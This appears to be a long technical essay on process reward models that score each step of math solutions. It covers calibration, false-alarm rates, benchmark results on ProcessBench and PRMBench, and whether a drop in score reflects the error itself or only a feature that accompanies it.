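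The test used correct solutions to GSM8K problems, with one operator or number changed in each and the final answer left alone. The largest fall in the score from one token to the next was counted as a hit if it was close enough to the change, with two tolerances: within 1 token and within 7 tokens. The chance levels below are the hit rates minus the reported gains over chance.

| Verifier built on | Every token, within 1 (chance) | Every token, within 7 (chance) | 15-token blocks (chance) |
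|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The abstract reports the 86.1% result, but chance alone would give 56% in that test. The 65.8% in the strictest test is better evidence because it is more than five times the chance level. Sharp drops in these scores clearly tend to occur where the team had altered the text.

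Natural mistakes may be harder to find than the ones in this test. Fanconi and colleagues had trained the verifier on the same kinds of error, flipped operators and altered numbers. The rest of each altered solution still followed the original numbers, whereas a solver that makes a real mistake usually carries it into later steps. And because every test solution contained a change, the experiment couldn't measure how often the rule would flag an error in a correct solution. The team reports no hit rate for natural mistakes, but gives individual examples where the score falls at one. These include the line "12 - 2/3(12) = 4", where the arithmetic is right and the error must be in the set-up.

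### Can the scores be taken at face value?

The 0.5 cutoff and the first-error formulas only make sense if the scores are calibrated. For example, about 70% of the steps that score about 0.7 should turn out well.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the scores into bins, finds the gap between each bin's average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If the scores in a bin average 0.9 and only 60% of those cases turn out well, the gap is 0.3. The Brier score is a simpler measure, the average squared difference between each score and the actual outcome.

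The definition of a good outcome again depends on the target. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) chose success probability in *Know What You Don't Know*. For each partial solution from six solvers, they sampled continuations and compared the share that reached the right answer with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The problems came from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a much harder competition. They then replaced the PRM's head with one trained on such success rates, using 500 other MATH problems. These are the ECE values before and after this change.

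| Solver | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Almost all of the original error is overestimation. Park and colleagues call the PRM overconfident, which it is as a predictor of success. But Qwen trained this PRM on step labels filtered for agreement with a judge model, so it should give a correct opening step a high score even when the solver will probably fail later. Some of the measured error must come from comparing the scores with success rates, which they weren't trained to estimate. The PRM also has no information about the solver, as Park and colleagues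 acknowledge, so it gives the same text the same score whichever solver will continue it and can't match the success rates of all six.

A PRM that output nearly zero for everything would match the table's best figure, 0.004, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt. With a variant of ECE that weights all bins equally, the correction slightly increased the error for two of the six solvers on MATH500.

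Park and colleagues also tried standard corrections that apply one curve to all scores. These often failed on AIME, because two steps with the same score can have very different chances of leading to a correct answer. A curve that preserves the order of the scores does not change which step scores lowest, but it can change which step is the first to score below 0.5 and which has the largest drop. Their own correction also uses the hidden state, so it can change the order. They used the corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample, and did not test them for locating errors. There is some reason to doubt that errors would be easier to locate, since the correction moves the scores away from step correctness and towards success probability.

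*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also compares scores with success rates from sampled continuations. These rates contain sampling noise, so even perfect scores would have a Brier score of about 0.03 with eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5.

Comparing scores with step correctness is more relevant to locating errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this with a judge model that answers whether a given step is correct. On ProcessBench, a correction based on 100 labels reduced the judge's step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. According to the paper, however, a constant score can also reach an ECE of zero. If 90% of steps are correct, a verifier that outputs 0.9 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which steps are wrong. Its Brier score would be 0.09, while a verifier that gave every correct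 step 1 and every incorrect step 0 would get 0. Good calibration therefore makes the numbers in the first-error formula more believable, but doesn't make them informative about where the error is.

### Scores with error bars

A score of 0.58 could be a confident estimate or a very uncertain one. A few recent PRMs output a second number that distinguishes the two.

Li and colleagues train a PRM to output a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success probabilities between 0 and 1. Its mean μ is the usual score, and its concentration κ controls how narrow the curve is. The standard deviation is

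σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

Ordinary training on soft labels treats 8 successes in 16 continuations as a success probability of exactly 0.5. Li and colleagues instead train the PRM to assign high probability to the observed count. A second penalty discourages high concentration where the mean disagrees with the count.

Suppose the pens scores came from such a PRM. With κ = 99, the score at step 2 would be 0.58 ± 0.05. With κ = 4, it would be 0.58 ± 0.22, and the rise to 0.66 at step 3 would be well within the error. The error bars can also change which step is picked as the error. The plain cutoff picked step 4, but with κ = 4 throughout, a rule that picks the first step whose score minus one standard deviation is below 0.5 would pick step 2, because 0.58 − 0.22 = 0.36.

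The setup of that example favours the method. In the experiments, which used problems with images, the new training hardly changed error detection. On four base models, F1 on human step labels ranged from 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher than with an ordinary PRM. The training did help in choosing among 16 solutions, raising average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Both comparisons are fair, but the error-detection test applied a cutoff to a single score per step, so it didn't test whether the uncertainty could help locate errors more accurately.

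*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates the whole range of plausible success probabilities for each partial solution. Its method can give the value at any level, such as the value that the true success probability has a 10% chance of falling below. The correction by Park and colleagues gives such values only at levels fixed before training, and its 10% value can come out above its 50% value. Ma and colleagues guarantee the right order by using a method from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible.

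Ma and colleagues report that their method reduced ECE by an average of 69.5% on MATH problems and 51.6% on AIME, compared with 47.1% and 25.2% for their version of the earlier correction. The MATH figures include problems used for training. Their uncorrected errors are much higher than those Park and colleagues report for the same PRM and solvers (for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, 0.77 compared with 0.51), so the corrected values in the two papers are not comparable. Ma and colleagues say their method can't recover useful estimates from a PRM whose original scores are unreliable.

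In both designs, the uncertainty is about the probability of success. A wide error bar may only mean that the solution could still succeed or fail from this point, even when there is no doubt about the step itself.

Ye and colleagues measure uncertainty about the step itself. They sample ten written critiques of it from a judge model, each ending in a verdict, and compute the entropy of the verdicts, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. Entropy distinguished the judge's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is modest but useful, particularly because the judge was often wrong. It judged 78.6% of the steps correctly, while always answering "no error" would have been correct for 88.8%, since only 11.2% of the steps contained errors.

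### False alarms add up

Most steps in most solutions are correct, so a verifier has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, independently of each other, a correct solution with n steps has a 0.97^n chance of getting no flags. At that rate, 14% of correct 5-step solutions and 46% of correct 20-step solutions get at least one flag. To keep the figure at 5% for 20 steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.26%.

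Treating false alarms as independent is a simplification. If they cluster in the same solutions, perhaps because the verifier is less accurate on certain problems, fewer solutions are affected. In the extreme case where every step of an affected solution is flagged, 3% of solutions are affected, whatever their length.

False alarms also hide real errors, because the usual rule takes the first flagged step as the location of the error. Suppose the first error is in step 20 and the verifier never misses an error. The rule still gives the right step only if none of the 19 earlier steps triggers a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 3% per step, the chance of that is 56%.

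Calibration doesn't remove the problem. *E-valuator* (2025) tested verifiers that monitor AI agents step by step, where a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. A cutoff on the scores did not reliably keep false alarms below the intended rate, whether the scores were raw or recalibrated. The paper explains that even a guarantee at every step would not carry over to the whole run. Its own method treats the run as a sequential test, in which evidence builds up and one may stop at any time. This kept false alarms below the intended rate on all the datasets. The same procedure on raw scores also controlled false alarms, but caught fewer failing runs.

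A plot can also hide how small chances of error add up over many steps. If each score is the probability that its own step is correct, and all 20 steps of a solution score 0.97, every step is green, but the probability that the whole solution is correct is only 54%. At 23 steps it falls below one half.

### Colours and step boundaries

Readers of a coloured solution apply the rules by eye, so the colour scale partly determines which step they pick as the error. For example, a correct solution might have scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.95. If the scale runs from red at 0 to green at 1, all four steps are green. If the plotting software stretches the scale to fit these scores, the last step is fully red. A stretched scale always colours some step fully red, just as the lowest-score rule always picks a step.

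Which step has the largest drop can also depend on the units. Fanconi and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.97 is only 0.029 in probability but 3.4 in log-odds, whereas a fall from 0.97 to 0.58 is 0.39 in probability but 3.2 in log-odds.

When their verifier scores only every fifteenth token, Fanconi and colleagues copy each score back onto the tokens before it, reasoning that the last token has the most context. If the text is coloured by score, the red that marks low scores can therefore begin up to 14 tokens before the mistake. A reader may then think the words before the mistake caused the low score.

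Finally, the error location depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Suppose steps 2 and 3 of the pens solution were written on a single line. If each score covers the whole solution so far, the combined step should get the score that step 3 had, and the profile becomes 0.97, 0.66, 0.41 and 0.08. The drops are then 0.31, 0.25 and 0.33, so the largest-drop rule now picks the final answer instead of the wrong sum. If each score covers a single step, the combined step should get about 0.58 × 0.66 = 0.38. That is below 0.5, so the cutoff now picks the line containing the wrong sum, which it had missed before.

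## How often do the scores point to the right step?

Most of the published evidence comes from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 worked solutions in which people marked the first error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The models broke lines in very different places, so the team used another model to re-divide the solutions into steps that each complete a piece of reasoning.

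People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. They used reference solutions because even they had hesitated over olympiad problems without them. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept, or a missing justification that affects whether the solution is valid. Three people checked each solution, and if they disagreed, the team brought in a fourth and then a fifth. The team kept a solution only if three people gave the same answer. About 30% of the solutions were discarded.

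This filter probably makes ProcessBench easier than real use, since it removes solutions whose first error is hard to locate. Even among the solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones.

To test a PRM, the team takes the first step that it labels incorrect. For PRMs that output only a number, this means the first score below a cutoff, which the team chose on GSM8K. Two accuracies follow. One, a, is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM picks exactly the marked step. The other, b, is the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

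F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

If a is 40% and b is 90%, F1 is 55%, while the plain average would be 65%. A verifier that never flags anything has a = 0 and so an F1 of 0, even though it passes every correct solution. Flagging a step that is one away from the error counts as a miss.

### Results since 2024

The first six rows below show results that Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024. The last two rows show results that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reported for two PRMs that the same Qwen group released a month later. All figures are percentages except the F1 scores, which are averages over the four collections.

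| Verifier | GSM8K, right step found | GSM8K, correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH, right step found | Omni-MATH, correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4 | 91.7 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
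| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 | 96.4 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 | 97.9 | 64.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The early PRMs did tolerably on school problems and badly on hard ones. Skywork-PRM-7B went from an F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, and choosing the best cutoff for Omni-MATH itself raised this only to 23.1. Another open PRM, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, found the marked step in 8.2% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions. Those solutions have 8.9 steps on average, so picking a step at random would have been right at least 11% of the time. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because a random pick always names some step and the PRM sometimes lets a faulty solution through.)

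The prompted models are general language models acting as critics. They reason about the solution in writing before naming the first faulty paragraph, so they used more computation than a PRM that outputs a score directly. QwQ's figures also come from a majority vote over eight attempts. With a single attempt (always taking the most likely next token), its average F1 was only 49.1.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for general models. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all reached an average F1 between 84 and 85, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79.8. None of them matches the 87.9 of o1-mini, a much older model. It is unlikely that two years of progress made models worse at checking this kind of mathematics. The 2026 test asked for a label on every step, whereas the earlier one asked for a single step number. Some of the remaining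 "errors" may also be cases where a strong model has good reason to disagree with the marked step. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of their labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems.

Of the PRMs in these comparisons that only output scores, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did best. How far one can trust a flag from it depends on how many of the solutions are faulty to begin with. Take 100 solutions at the level of Omni-MATH, half of them faulty, and use the accuracies in the table:

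- About 32 of the 50 faulty solutions get their first flag on the right step.
- About 11 of the 50 correct solutions get a flag they don't deserve.
- The other 18 faulty solutions get either a flag on the wrong step or no flag at all. The published figures don't separate the two.

So between 53% and 75% of the flagged solutions are flagged at the right step. If only 10 of the 100 solutions are faulty, the figure drops to about 25% at best, because most of the flags are then on correct solutions. This drop doesn't show up in a benchmark where more than half of the solutions are faulty.

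### Choosing answers and finding errors

A PRM that is good at picking solutions with the right answer is not necessarily good at finding errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested many verifiers on both tasks, and the following pairs show this more clearly than an average would.

| Verifier | Picking from eight solutions (average accuracy, %) | Finding the first error (average F1) |
|---|---|---|
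| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The first two verifiers are equally good at picking, but one has twice the other's F1 at finding errors. The last two are almost equally good at picking, even though one is an outcome reward model (ORM).

One reason is that picking a solution is much easier than finding the wrong step, since a low score on any step is enough to mark down a bad solution. The test also leaves little room to improve on taking the most common of the eight answers, which gets 66.2%. A perfect picker would get 74.7%, because none of the eight answers is right for the remaining problems.

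Another reason is that the picking test can lower a verifier's score for correctly finding errors, because it counts a solution with a right final answer as good even if one of its steps is faulty. In the sample that became ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right final answer contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that PRMs get inflated scores for picking solutions because they accept ones that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. They tested this on the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the error 58.1% of the time on average and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B 13.9%. But the averages give GSM8K a quarter of the weight, and only seven of the 521 solutions come from it. Without GSM8K, the 72B Qwen PRM averages 67.9% on these solutions and 69.0% on all faulty ones. Skywork-PRM-7B shows a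 larger gap, 18.0% against 25.2%. So a right final answer doesn't seem to keep the better PRMs from finding an earlier mistake, and the weaker ones miss most mistakes whatever the answer is.

The final step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions for four PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM). The share was much lower for the team's own two Qwen PRMs. The paper concludes that tuning PRMs to pick among solutions produces models that judge the answer instead of the steps.

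That may be right, but the pattern doesn't establish it. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and in a solution with a wrong answer, the chance of reaching the correct answer is zero by the last step. A PRM that learned its target perfectly would therefore also give the last step its lowest score. Whatever the cause, the lowest score is a poor guide to the first error for these four PRMs. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall in the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps two to six for the harder collections.

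### Which errors do PRMs miss?

ProcessBench records where an error is but not what kind it is. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, which sorts errors by kind and has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found the change correct and reasonable in more than 92% of them. The solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, and the first faulty step is on average the eighth.

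Eight of the nine categories contain flaws. The ninth contains different correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether a PRM accepts them all. The scores below are out of 100 and are based on F1 for faulty steps, adjusted for a verifier's tendency towards one verdict. The weakest models in the comparison score a little under 50 overall.

| Category | What is wrong | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
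|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | A step adds nothing | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | The reasoning returns to an earlier step | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A necessary condition is missing | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Domain consistency | A rule from elsewhere does not hold here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Step consistency | A step contradicts another step | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
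| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement looks right | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Empirical soundness | A step contradicts an established fact | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Confidence invariance | A false claim comes with great confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing | 95.3 | 99.4 | 96.2 |

PRMs do best on false statements and worst on steps that are unnecessary, circular or missing a condition. The low figure for redundancy may not be a failure, because a redundant step is true and a PRM trained to judge truth should score it highly. Missing conditions are a more serious problem for anyone reading a plot of the scores, because there is no false sentence to colour red.

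The high scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because a PRM that never flags anything would also score very well there.

In an example at the start of the paper, two PRMs score a solution written by OpenAI's o1 model differently. Step 2 of the solution is redundant, and step 5 contradicts step 3 and relies on an incorrect theory. Math-Shepherd-7B passes step 5. ReasonEval-34B flags step 5 but also flags step 4, which is fine. A reader who took ReasonEval-34B's first flag as the location of the error would therefore blame the wrong step, even though the model also flagged step 5.

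The right answer in this example also depends on the benchmark. PRMBench counts the redundant step 2 as the first error. Under ProcessBench's definitions, a true but unnecessary step is probably not an error, so the first error would be in step 5. This difference may partly explain why even strong models do poorly at finding the first error in PRMBench. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested in 2026 named it in only 47% to 49% of cases. Redundant and circular solutions make up about a quarter of the set, so they can't account for the whole shortfall.

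### High scores for plausible wrong steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used PRMBench to measure missed errors and false alarms separately. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 69.3% of the faulty steps but wrongly flagged only 4.3% of the correct ones. The paper reports the first figure as the false-positive rate because it treats "correct" as the positive verdict.

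Some of those green steps are the redundant ones, which arguably should be green. But the rate is too high for redundant steps to explain all of it, and other verifiers show the same tendency. ReasonEval-7B caught 21.2% of the faulty steps. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, caught 58.2% but also rejected 17% of the correct steps.

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data, in which correct steps far outnumber faulty ones, and the usual training method, which judges each step on its own. A PRM can do well on such data by accepting any step that reads smoothly. Their experiments support the second cause more than the first. When they trained the Qwen PRM further with the usual method on equal numbers of correct and faulty steps, the false-positive rate fell only to 67.3%. When they used the same data but trained the PRM to score the correct step in each pair above the faulty one, the rate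 fell to 61.8%. Balancing the data therefore did little by itself, although they tested this by further training a finished PRM, not by training one from scratch.

Their full method, PRISM, needs many such pairs, but PRM800K provides only about 26,000. The team made more by taking a later step from the same solution and placing it too early. In the pens problem, a solver might write "20 − 17 = 3" right after "4 × 3 = 12". The subtraction is true, but nothing has yet established the total of 17. PRISM trains the PRM to prefer the proper next step to the early one. A low score from a PRM trained this way can therefore mean that a true step came too soon, which a reader looking for false statements would not expect.

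PRISM lowered the false-positive rate, the share of faulty steps scored as correct, from 69.3% to 47.1%. That is a drop of 22 percentage points, or about a third, though the abstract calls it a 22% reduction. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 12.7% of correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues describe this increase as small, but it matters a great deal to someone reading a plot, because most steps are correct. An average PRMBench solution has 2.1 faulty steps and 11.3 correct ones. From these figures, PRISM flags more steps and catches more of the errors, but only about 44% of its flags are on faulty steps, compared with about 57% of the original PRM's.

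The team accepts this because it wants a PRM for choosing solutions and training solvers. Suppose a verifier passes every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones, and one picks at random among those that pass. If the solver is right with probability p, then however many solutions one samples, the chance of picking a correct one never exceeds

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the ceiling is 68%. A verifier that wrongly rejects some good solutions but passes no bad ones has no such ceiling, since one can sample more solutions. This argument doesn't apply to finding errors, because a reader has only one solution and can't make up for a false alarm by sampling another.

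The PRISM paper's table shows no consistent F1 gain on ProcessBench, although the abstract says PRISM improves F1 on both benchmarks. By the last reported round of training, F1 had risen from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, slipped from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH, and fallen from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, the PRM found the right step in 58.5% of the faulty solutions, up from 54.6%, but passed only 72.6% of the correct ones, down from 85.5%.

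### When the marked step is open to dispute

All of these figures treat the benchmark's label as the truth. This was also a problem for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, whose verifier did well on proofs and badly on ProcessBench. They get their labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. A language model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean's formal language. If Lean rejects a formal step, a second model classifies the error as either mathematical or only in the formal writing. The first step with a mathematical error and all the steps after it get the label "incorrect".

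The team trained a small model on these labels and an identical one on PRM800K. Unlike the PRMs whose scores people plot, both models write out their reasoning before they label the steps, but they too have to find where an error begins. The Lean-trained verifier was better on four of five benchmarks, but on ProcessBench its average F1 was 74.9, against 83.0 for the model trained on PRM800K.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main cause is a difference in what counts as an error. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. In ProcessBench, by contrast, a gap in the justification is an error only if the solution's validity depends on it. A verifier trained on the stricter rule should therefore flag steps too early by ProcessBench's standards. At three successive points in a longer training run, the number of flags before the marked step rose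 from 158 to 236 and then to 379, about 17% of the faulty solutions in the benchmark.

The trend fits the explanation, but the team says it hasn't tested it. Only the last two points share training data, and nobody has checked whether the early flags fall on steps that lack a justification. They could just as well be false alarms. There is some reason to suspect this, because the labels are noisy. The team had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, without showing it the labels, and it judged 13 to be correct and justified. A verifier trained on such labels may have learned to flag sound steps.

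One proof from the paper shows how hard it can be to locate the first error. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four that multiply to a perfect fourth power. Each number belongs to one of 512 groups, depending on which of its prime factors occur an odd number of times, and two numbers from the same group multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is the argument that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a group, so one can keep removing such pairs until at most 512 numbers are left. Step 6 is a count of the square roots of the pairs' products.

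Lean rejected the formal version of step 5, so the error is labeled at that step. The verifier from the longer training run also placed the error there. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the first five steps and rejected step 6.

Step 5 looks mathematically sound. Step 6 is more doubtful, because different pairs can have the same product. For example, 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both give 16, whose square root is 4. Counting square roots can therefore give a smaller number than counting pairs. A human marker might well flag step 6, as two of the models did, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

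### Long solutions and other subjects

ProcessBench provides little evidence about long solutions. Fewer than 10% of the solutions in each of its four collections have 15 steps or more, and none of the twelve solvers is a reasoning model that writes at length and revises as it goes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 85.5% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. If false alarms were independent of each other, this would correspond to a false alarm on about 1.8% of steps. At that rate, the PRM would pass only about 40% of correct 50-step solutions, though this extrapolation is not safe.

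Long solutions also contain more repairs, and a benchmark of first errors doesn't record whether a later step puts things right. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repairs into the score. At each step, their PRM outputs a probability α that the step breaks a sound solution and a probability β that it repairs a broken one. If g is the probability that the solution is free of unresolved errors, then

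new g = g × (1 − α) + (1 − g) × β.

Suppose g is 1 before a wrong sum, and the sum gets α = 0.8. Then g falls to 0.2. If the next step corrects the sum and gets α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, g rises to 0.91. A plot of α would still show where the error came in, and a plot of β would show where it was corrected. A single line can't show both as clearly.

It is unclear how well a PRM can learn β. Gan and colleagues use human labels from PRM800K, where labelling mostly stopped at the first error, so the labels contain few or no examples of repairs. The PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from whether the final answer is right. The team reports improvements in guiding a solver's search, choosing solutions and training solvers, but none of these results measures whether a high α falls on the right step.

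There is even less evidence outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Molfese and colleagues, which found that leading PRMs generalise poorly beyond mathematics, particularly to commonsense reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM helps to choose between computer programs, but that is again a different task from finding the faulty line.

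Pisano and Navigli try to improve step scores with planning puzzles, such as moving blocks or sliding tiles, in which a program can compute the exact consequences of every move. They generated nearly a million steps this way and report that adding them to the usual training data helps, especially on benchmarks outside mathematics. The labels are 0 for an impossible move, 0.25 for a move that makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 for one that has to be undone later, 0.75 for a legal detour, and 1 for a move on a shortest route. Only an impossible move is an error in the sense of ProcessBench. A PRM trained on these labels may therefore give a low score to a legal move that leads to a dead end, and a high score to a detour.

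## In what sense could step scores be an explanation?

A verifier can flag the step that contains an error because of something other than the error. Benchmarks don't reveal this, because they only compare the flagged step with the one people marked. Showing that the error caused the drop in score therefore requires different evidence from showing where the error is.

### Two arguments from the same drop

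Finding an error from a plot takes a short argument:

1. The score falls at step t.
2. When this verifier's score falls like that, the step usually contains an error.
3. So step t probably contains an error.

None of this requires knowing how the verifier works, just as one can forecast rain from a falling barometer without knowing what is inside it.

The argument depends entirely on premise 2, which one can check by comparing flags with human labels. The premise is often doubtful. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes detecting faulty steps as difficult even for strong PRMs. Whether the premise holds depends as much on the solutions as on the PRM, since even a good PRM's flags can be mostly false alarms when few solutions are faulty.

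The causal claim needs a different argument:

1. The score falls at step t.
2. Step t contains an error.
3. So the score fell because of the error.

Even if we are certain that a step is wrong and that its score fell, it doesn't follow that the error lowered the score. A wrong step also differs from a typical correct one in other ways, such as its wording, its length or the numbers in it, and any of these could have lowered the score. The inference also needs the premise that the score would not have fallen if the step had been correct but otherwise the same. Better benchmark results can't establish this, because a verifier could find every error in a benchmark by relying on something that merely accompanies errors there.

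### Two imagined verifiers

In the earlier example of the pens and the notebook, the solver writes "12 + 5 = 18" in step 2. Two verifiers could both give this solution the same five scores as before.

The first verifier, the adder, recomputes 12 + 5, gets 17, and lowers its score because the step has 18. The second, the spotter, lowers its score when a step contains an 18, without doing any addition, because 18 happened to be rare in correct solutions to shopping problems in its training data. The two plots are identical, so studying them can't show which verifier produced which. To tell them apart, one has to change the solution and run both verifiers again.

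| Change | Step 2 now | Correct? | Adder's score | Spotter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 5 = 18 | no | low | low |
| Repair the sum | 12 + 5 = 17 | yes | high | high |
| Reword the step | Adding the notebook makes 18 | no | low | low |
| Use another wrong total | 12 + 5 = 16 | no | low | high |
| Make the notebook cost $6 | 12 + 6 = 18 | yes | high | low |
| Add a stray number | 12 + 5 = 17, and the notebook has 18 pages | yes | high | low |

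Repairing the sum is the most natural experiment, but it doesn't separate them because it removes the error and the unusual number together, so both scores recover. The last three changes do separate them because each alters only the error or only the unusual number.

A real verifier could well respond to both the unusual number and the wrong sum. If it scored "12 + 5 = 16" at 0.75, each would seem to explain part of the original drop. One solution would not be enough to establish this, because 16 may also be unusual in some way, so one would want hundreds of such pairs.

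The spotter is an exaggerated example, but the worry behind it is realistic. The spotter marks down correct steps that look odd, and the PRMs that Agrawal and colleagues tested make the opposite error of passing wrong steps that look normal.

For locating errors, the cause of the scores doesn't matter as long as new solutions resemble those in the benchmark used to measure the verifier's accuracy. If 18 is nearly always wrong in the benchmark, the adder and the spotter get equally good results. But if the shop starts selling notebooks at $6, the spotter will flag correct sums, even though its benchmark score hasn't changed. So the cause matters even for localisation, because it determines where premise 2 will stop being true. It matters more if a solver trains on the scores, since the solver would learn from the spotter's scores to avoid writing 18.

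### Plausible and faithful explanations

Interpretability researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. "The score fell because 12 + 5 is not 18" is plausible for both imagined verifiers, but faithful only for the adder. "The score fell because 18 is a rare number" is faithful for the spotter, but would convince almost nobody.

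Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Two of their guidelines apply to score plots. They argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness against human-provided correct answers, since these reflect what the model should do. ProcessBench consists of such answers, so an F1 of 78 on it is evidence that a verifier's flags agree with human marks, but it doesn't show why the verifier flagged those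 steps.

A user study wouldn't settle this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Likewise, coloured steps might help teachers mark faster whichever of the two verifiers coloured them.

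They also warn against accepting a model as "inherently interpretable" because of its design. They think this claim should be verified like any other. The same applies to Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 description of their token-level scores as "immediately interpretable".

### What a score plot does report

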